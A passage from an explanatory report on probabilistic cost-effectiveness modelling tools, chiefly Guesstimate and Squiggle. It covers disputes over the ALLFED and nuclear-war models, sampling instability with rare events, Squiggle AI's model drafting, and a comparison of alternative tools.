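Another commenter asked how ALLFED could already have prevented about 5% of the long-term loss from food shortfalls, as the survey implied, when it had mostly produced papers and workshops. Denkenberger thought the figure was a little high, but that governments might find the group's material online during a disaster and cooperate instead of fighting over food. That is possible, but the survey is weak evidence for the figure because it had only a handful of respondents, one of them the group's co-founder.

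Sempere disagreed strongly with inputs such as the chance of cost overruns and the effect of the foods if governments used them. The fall from 95% to 50% implies a very large disagreement. If the ratio between foods and AI safety is lognormal, Denkenberger's two percentages put its median at about 230 for the next dollar, while Sempere's 50% puts it at 1. Sempere stood by the 50% but thought the 15% was too low. He concluded that the original 95% was untrustworthy but that the case for having some organisation in this field was fairly solid. His main remaining doubt was whether ALLFED could do the work competently and cheaply, which the model didn't cover.

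The journal article was also the first paper that The Unjournal, a group that publishes expert evaluations of research, put before outside reviewers.

### Deaths in a nuclear war

Luisa Rodriguez's *How many people would be killed as a direct result* (2019) uses Guesstimate to estimate direct deaths from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Her model depends mainly on whether each country attacks only military targets or cities as well, how many targets it hits, how large its weapons are and how many people live nearby. For an American first strike on Russian nuclear forces, she used an earlier study of an attack with 1,289 warheads to estimate 4.9 to 14 million deaths. Adding the Russian strikes and the possibility of attacks on cities raised the estimate to 35 million, with a 90% range of 23 to 50 million.

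Readers then found problems, and Rethink Priorities' *Updated estimates of the severity of a nuclear war* raised the estimated death toll to 51 million, with a range of 30 to 75 million. The new mean was just above the top of the old range. Rodriguez had accidentally cut off the tails of the distributions for the number of weapons that would hit cities, and had used a simplified formula for the deaths. A related model of smoke from burning cities had three typing errors in its formulas. She corrected these problems and also allowed for several bombs falling on one large city and for military targets near large populations. The mean amount of smoke rose from 20 to 30 million tonnes, but the chance of a severe nuclear winter rose from just under 1% to about 11%. The threshold for a severe winter was 50 million tonnes, far out in the tail of the original distribution, so a modest shift in the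 distribution put many more samples above it.

The old ranges reflected uncertainty about the inputs, but could not account for a mistake in a formula. Publishing the model gave other people a chance to find such a mistake.

### Rare events and very wide ranges

Rodriguez's estimate of deaths assumes that the war happens. She separately estimated the chance of a war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. Multiplying that by 51 million deaths gives about 194,000 expected deaths a year.

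A modeller might instead use Guesstimate to randomly determine whether the war occurs in each sample. It would occur in about 19 of the 5,000 samples on average, but in some runs the count would be 12 and in others 26. The estimate of expected deaths would therefore vary between about 120,000 and 270,000 a year with no change in the inputs.

This problem is much worse for rarer events. An event with a 1-in-1,000 chance appears about five times in 5,000 samples, and two to nine times is normal. A 1-in-a-million event is absent from 99.5% of runs, so the estimated value of preventing it is zero. In nearly all the other runs it appears once, which makes the estimate 200 times too high. Entering the probability as a number or a range and multiplying by it avoids this, because every sample then includes a small part of the loss. The 0.1% chance of an enormous future population that a commenter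 wanted in the MIRI model should be entered the same way, or about five samples will determine the mean.

Very wide ranges cause a similar problem even without a yes-or-no event. A lognormal distribution with a 90% range of 1 to 10,000 has a median of 100 but a mean of about 5,000. The top 1% of samples, or 50 in a run of 5,000, account for about two thirds of that mean. Values above 2 million account for almost a quarter of it, but they appear on average only once per run. More than a third of runs contain no such value, and the means of those runs average about 3,900. A single sample of 50 million adds 10,000 to a run's mean.

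Drawing more samples steadies the mean, and a formula gives the mean of a single lognormal exactly, but the result still depends on an upper end that the author guessed. If the author types 100,000 instead of 10,000, the median roughly triples to 316, while the mean rises from 5,000 to 144,000. Few people could say which upper end better matches their beliefs about the value of AI safety research.

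Denkenberger ran into this problem in 2017, when some of his results could change by a factor of two each time the model loaded. In 2018 he suggested that the probability of one option being better than the other was more robust than the ratio of their means. That probability does vary less between runs. With 5,000 samples, a figure of 95% typically moves by only about 0.3 percentage points. But a donor who wants to maximise expected value still needs the means, because an option that is usually worse can have the higher mean if it is occasionally far better.

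### The objection to invented inputs

Critics of these models often argue that they make guesswork look more precise than it is. The person who doubted MIRI's chances said that any number of other distributions were at least as plausible as the team's, and could make MIRI look almost worthless. Using a range doesn't fully solve this problem, because the author has to invent its ends and shape too. People may also repeat the result without its caveats. ALLFED linked to the food model in its 2020 highlights and claimed that its work offered the highest expected value at the margin for improving the long-term future. Sempere quoted this claim, then showed that different inputs cut the 95% to 50%.

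Defenders reply that explicit numbers show people where they disagree. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy used a model this way to study a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about the risk from superintelligent AI. The food model also supports this view. Denkenberger and Sandberg reached similar averages but differed by a factor of 100 on food shortfalls, which they might never have noticed without the models. Sempere rejected many of Denkenberger's inputs but was glad to have a model that "gives something to disagree about".

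The reply is a convincing defence of building and publishing models, but it doesn't justify trusting a headline claim such as "95% confidence", which is based on one person's inputs. A donor learns more from seeing how much the answer changes when a sceptic enters their own estimates in the same model, and for the food model it changed a lot.

### A larger model of catastrophic risk

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released its own web program for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risks. It draws 150,000 samples, 30 times as many as Guesstimate, and decides some events at random in each one. If a project fails, the sample records no benefit, and if it backfires, the benefit is negative. This shows users how often their money would achieve nothing, which would be hidden if the program just multiplied the benefit by the probability of success.

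When users let the model run far into the future, the average value of work against existential risk switches between positive and negative from one run to the next, and settles only after billions of samples. This happens because in some samples a project saves a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy, and in others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. By default, the program counts only the next thousand years, which avoids the most extreme cases.

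Over longer periods, the result depends mostly on how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they settle space, and nobody has good evidence about either. The developers warned that putting a distribution on such a quantity can create false confidence, and that the program was unsuitable for definitive comparisons between causes. They also worried that it draws every input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would have expanded fastest, the expected value of work against existential risk could be massively negative.

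## When to use another tool, and how Guesstimate led to Squiggle

Gooen set up Guesstimate as a start-up, although he built it primarily for effective altruists comparing causes, according to QURI's *About* page. In March 2016, two months after launch, Guesstimate added subscriptions for people who wanted to keep their models private. Version 1.0 came out on 5 October, probably in 2016, although the release notes leave out the year. It included shared "facts", figures that an organisation stores once and uses in many models. A release the next day let users export facts directly from their models.

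Suppose a charity estimates its cost per household visit in one model and needs the figure in five others. The model's author exports the cell, and Guesstimate gives it a hashtag. Colleagues type the hashtag into their own formulas, where the figure updates whenever the original changes. Guesstimate's *Organization Metrics* also describes a map of which models use which figures.

In 2018 Gooen joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to study forecasting. While there, he told Hacker News readers that he and his cofounder Matthew were happy with the state of Guesstimate. He said several customers seemed pleased, but the founders saw few obvious ways to earn much more and had run out of obvious improvements. They would keep the site running without developing it much further. Models that readers posted in the same discussion had numbers as high as 11,850, so if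 the site numbers models in order, users had started about 12,000 by then.

QURI says it was founded in 2019 to house Gooen's projects and a forecasting venture by Ben Goldhaber and Jacob Lagerros. Gooen left Oxford in 2020 to work on QURI full-time. By June 2022 it had received more than $850,000 from two funders, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page. QURI took over Guesstimate in 2023.

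QURI went into maintenance mode in 2026 and no longer develops new software or does new research. Gooen left for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, partly because he had become more worried that very capable AI would arrive soon. QURI has no full-time staff, but it has enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep. Guesstimate still gets security updates, and QURI reviews outside contributions to the code when it can, but it plans no major changes. Public models remain free, and private ones require a paid plan. Organisations that don't want to depend on an unstaffed website can run the open-source code on their own servers.

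A reader of the announcement asked why Guesstimate and its successor had not succeeded as businesses. Gooen replied that the market was small and that reaching a larger one would probably have meant changing the product. He was also more motivated to help altruists and nonprofits than to pursue corporate deals.

### Where the grid stops working

Guesstimate's visible arrows are helpful in a model with ten cells but a nuisance in one with two hundred. Repeated calculations are also a problem. An evaluator who wants to apply a 15-cell model of a health programme to ten countries needs ten copies of the cells, 150 in all. If they later find a mistake in a formula, they have to correct it ten times. Shared facts don't solve this, because they carry a value from one model to another but not the calculation that produced it.

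Quantities that change over time are awkward for the same reason. A 40-year forecast needs a separate set of cells for each year.

QURI released Squiggle in early access in 2022 and described it as "Guesstimate as a programming language". The language keeps the "low to high" notation for ranges, so an author can write the charity example from the start of this report almost as it appears on the grid:

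```
peopleReached = 100 to 400
yearsEach = 0.01 to 0.1
healthyYears = peopleReached * yearsEach
```

Squiggle treats both ranges as lognormal and shows a distribution for each line. The names also make the formula easier to read than one built from Guesstimate's letter codes. To reuse the calculation, the author turns it into a function, which is a named formula with blanks for its inputs:

```
yearsGained(budget, people, yearsEach) = budget / 1000 * people * yearsEach

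firstCharity = yearsGained(1000, 100 to 400, 0.01 to 0.1)
secondCharity = yearsGained(1000, 20 to 60, 0.1 to 0.5)
```

The invented second charity reaches fewer people but helps each one more. Its mean is 9.2 healthy years per $1,000, with a 90% range of 2.9 to 20.5. The first charity's mean is 8.8, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 24. Adding eight more charities would take eight more lines, and correcting the formula would still require changing only one line.

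A function can also take time as an input. QURI's demonstration estimates the number of piano tuners in New York if the city's population changes by between −1% and 5% a year. It defines the population as a function of the year, and Squiggle draws the curve over 40 years.

A Squiggle model is plain text, so standard programming tools can list every line that differs between two versions. This would have saved Norowitz from copying ACE's models into a spreadsheet to find the changed assumptions. Squiggle Hub, the website QURI launched in 2023 for saving and sharing models, keeps each model's revision history.

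The early version of Squiggle accepted only the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a range, and one user asked for others. QURI announced support for other percentiles in its *Squiggle 0.7.0* notes. An author who thinks in quartiles can now write `lognormal({p25: 10, p75: 40})`.

Switching from Guesstimate to Squiggle mainly means losing the visual grid. A reader who can follow arrows between labelled boxes may not be able to follow code, and Squiggle's *Introduction* says that Guesstimate is generally easier for people who don't program. It also warns of mathematical bugs in Squiggle and slow performance on sizeable models. Squiggle draws 1,000 samples by default, compared with Guesstimate's 5,000, so the simulated mean in the charity example is typically off by about 0.3 instead of 0.1. Users can raise the number to a million, which also helps with the rare events and very long tails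 that make Guesstimate's averages unstable.

Guesstimate's formula language was a fairly thin layer over a general mathematics library, and when QURI announced Squiggle, Gooen thought Squiggle might later replace it. That would have combined Guesstimate's grid with reusable functions, but it would also have taken a lot of work and broken compatibility with existing models. It's hard to see who would do this work now that QURI has no full-time staff.

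### The GiveDirectly estimate

Sam Nolan, one of Squiggle's developers, tried the language early on a serious model, GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analysis of GiveDirectly. GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households, mostly in Africa, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used it as a benchmark for other charities. In 2022, for example, GiveWell rated the Against Malaria Foundation 7.1 to 15.4 times as cost-effective, depending on the country. GiveWell's spreadsheet contained only point estimates. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell’s GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Nolan (2022) rewrote it in Squiggle and replaced the point estimates with distributions. He calculated the distributions formally where he had enough evidence and guessed the rest with help from Sempere.

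The model estimates the cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year, from a baseline of about $286. The mean was $468.93, with a 95% range of $130.56 to $1,185.44. Nolan considered this uncertainty low compared with that of other charities, and thought most of it probably came from the guesses.

He also found an inconsistency that changed the result. The spreadsheet treated every doubling as equally valuable, so doubling someone's consumption twice counted as two units. When GiveWell calculated how much to discount future benefits, however, it assumed that extra money matters less than this as people get richer. It used a utility function in which the value of consumption c is

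u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), with η = 1.59

Under this function, each doubling is worth 2^(−0.59), or 0.66, times the one before, so two doublings are worth 1.66 units. GiveDirectly's transfers usually raise consumption by less than 100%, and the change favours the charity by making small increases worth more. A 30% rise is worth 0.38 units if all doublings count equally and 0.43 units if η is 1.59. Using 1.59 throughout lowered the mean cost by 11%, from $466.34 to $415.87.

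One commenter pointed out that the analysis Nolan linked to support a higher η used British data, and that Britain's income per person is more than 20 times Kenya's. Nolan agreed that η could easily have a different value and said he had entered it as a single number. His corrected range of $119.54 to $962.49 therefore leaves out the uncertainty about η, the assumption that produced the correction. The same kind of omission made ACE's range for shrimp stunning so narrow.

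The correction doesn't depend on distributions. Anyone who rewrote the spreadsheet carefully might have noticed that it used two different assumptions about the value of money. Nolan also acknowledged that he could have obtained all his results with Guesstimate or with Causal, a commercial web tool for business models, since he hadn't used Squiggle's functions. He mostly gained readability, with named quantities, explanations beside the calculations, and a way for readers to propose changes. One reader tried to reproduce the line `transfer_efficiency = 0.75 to 0.9` in Python and needed about a dozen lines.

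Another commenter, from a research group that already put ranges on its own estimates, asked whether the extra information was worth the time. Nolan's work took about 40 hours, not counting the development of Squiggle. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao (2022) then spent about 300 hours on a larger study of GiveWell's estimates, which they entered in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work. In a separate discussion, Nolan doubted that publishing lower and upper estimates for GiveWell's top charities would influence any decisions. The ranges would be more useful to someone deciding which input to research next.

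### Models written by AI

Gooen had seen experts struggle, and often make errors, with the basic programming that Guesstimate and Squiggle require. *Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025) presented a tool that writes the model for them. The user types a question, and a language model (at first Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) drafts the Squiggle code. The tool runs the code and sends any errors back to the language model to fix until the code works. The user can then ask for further rounds in which the AI checks suspicious results or improves the documentation. A model of 100 to 200 lines usually took 20 seconds to 3 minutes to generate and cost $0.10 to $0.35.

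The time Gooen needed to make a model fell from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. In the months before the announcement, 30 people outside his team ran the tool 168 times. He had no quantitative measure of the models' quality, partly because nobody knows the right answer to most cost-effectiveness questions.

One of his examples compares giving $1 billion to the Against Malaria Foundation with spending it on restoring Notre-Dame cathedral. The model estimated 8 million healthy years of life for the donation and 9,000 for the restoration, a gap so large that many bad assumptions would not change which did more good. In another example, the model estimated the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, a range Gooen called clearly overconfident. The AI often left out important considerations and gave ranges that were too narrow, and repeated runs could produce very different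 results. He recommended generating two to four models for each question and then making large changes to their assumptions.

QURI later moved the tool to newer AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Progress in AI weakens one argument for Squiggle, since a language that is easy to write matters less if people no longer write the code. A commenter on the 2025 announcement argued that interactive Python notebooks could do the same job and handle larger models. Gooen replied that Squiggle's interface suited this kind of estimation well and that the tool could switch to Python later. In 2026 he was less sure that Squiggle offered enough to win over a large company, since better language models had changed what people need from decision tools. Short, readable code still helps users check a model, because finding the assumption that determines the answer may take them much longer than it takes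 an AI to write the code.

### Learning from data

Neither Guesstimate nor Squiggle can do Bayesian inference, which revises a distribution for an unknown quantity in light of data. Both programs calculate a result from inputs, while Bayesian inference works back from observations to the inputs that could have produced them.

In the charity example, the author begins with a range of 0.01 to 0.1 healthy years gained per person. Suppose a trial then measures a gain of 0.06, with a margin of error of 0.034 to 0.107. On a logarithmic scale, the trial's standard deviation is half that of the original guess, so the trial gets four times the weight. The revised estimate has a median of 0.053 and a 90% range of 0.032 to 0.088. Using this estimate in the model raises the median result from 6.3 to 10.6 healthy years per $1,000 and narrows the 90% range from 1.6–24 to 4.5–25.

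This revision has a simple formula because both distributions are lognormal, so an author can calculate the new range separately and type it into Guesstimate. There is usually no such formula when the data are thousands of survey answers from several villages and the effect varies between villages. Probabilistic programming languages such as Stan and PyMC are built for these problems. The author describes how the unknown quantities would generate the data, and the software searches for values that fit both the data and the starting beliefs. In *givewell-analysis*, colehaus rebuilt GiveWell's models in Python with an earlier version of PyMC and used another package to find the inputs that mattered most.

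These languages take longer to learn, and Gooen estimated that some need ten seconds or more to start a small model that Squiggle runs in a tenth of a second. He suggested using one to analyse the data and then putting the results into Squiggle, where other people can explore them.

### Choosing a tool

*Squigglepy* adds Squiggle's ranges to Python, so someone who already works in the language can write `sq.to(100, 400)` and use the result with Python's statistical packages. Companies more often use @RISK or Crystal Ball, which add random sampling to Excel, or Analytica, a separate program that displays a model as a diagram of connected quantities. These three programs suit large models with many correlated inputs better than Guesstimate does, but a reader usually needs the same paid software to rerun the simulation. Guesstimate's documentation recommends experimenting quickly in Guesstimate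 first, then rebuilding the best model in Crystal Ball for detailed analysis.

| Tool | Interface | Correlated inputs | Reusable functions | Learning from data | Sharing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesstimate | Visual grid | Through a shared cell or imported samples | No | No | Web link | Free; private models paid |
| Squiggle | Short code with charts | Through a shared variable | Yes | No | Web link or text file | Free |
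| squigglepy | Python code | Set directly | Yes | Simple cases | Code file | Free |
| @RISK, Crystal Ball | Excel | Set directly | Through Excel | Can fit distributions to data | Excel file; add-in needed to rerun | Paid |
| Analytica | Diagram | Set directly | Yes | Limited | File for the same program | Paid; free edition for small models |
| Causal | Web-based business model | Through a shared variable | Limited | No | Web link | Commercial |
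| Stan, PyMC | Code | Part of the model | Yes | Yes, its main purpose | Code file | Free |

A first estimate with a dozen uncertain inputs is easiest to build and explain in Guesstimate. Squiggle is worth learning when the author wants to repeat the calculation for many charities, countries or years. When the inputs are the opinions of a whole team, the team can use Confido, a free tool that collects everyone's forecasts and estimates (Confido Institute, *Announcing the Confido app*, 2023). Members can answer before discussion so that the first speaker doesn't sway the rest.
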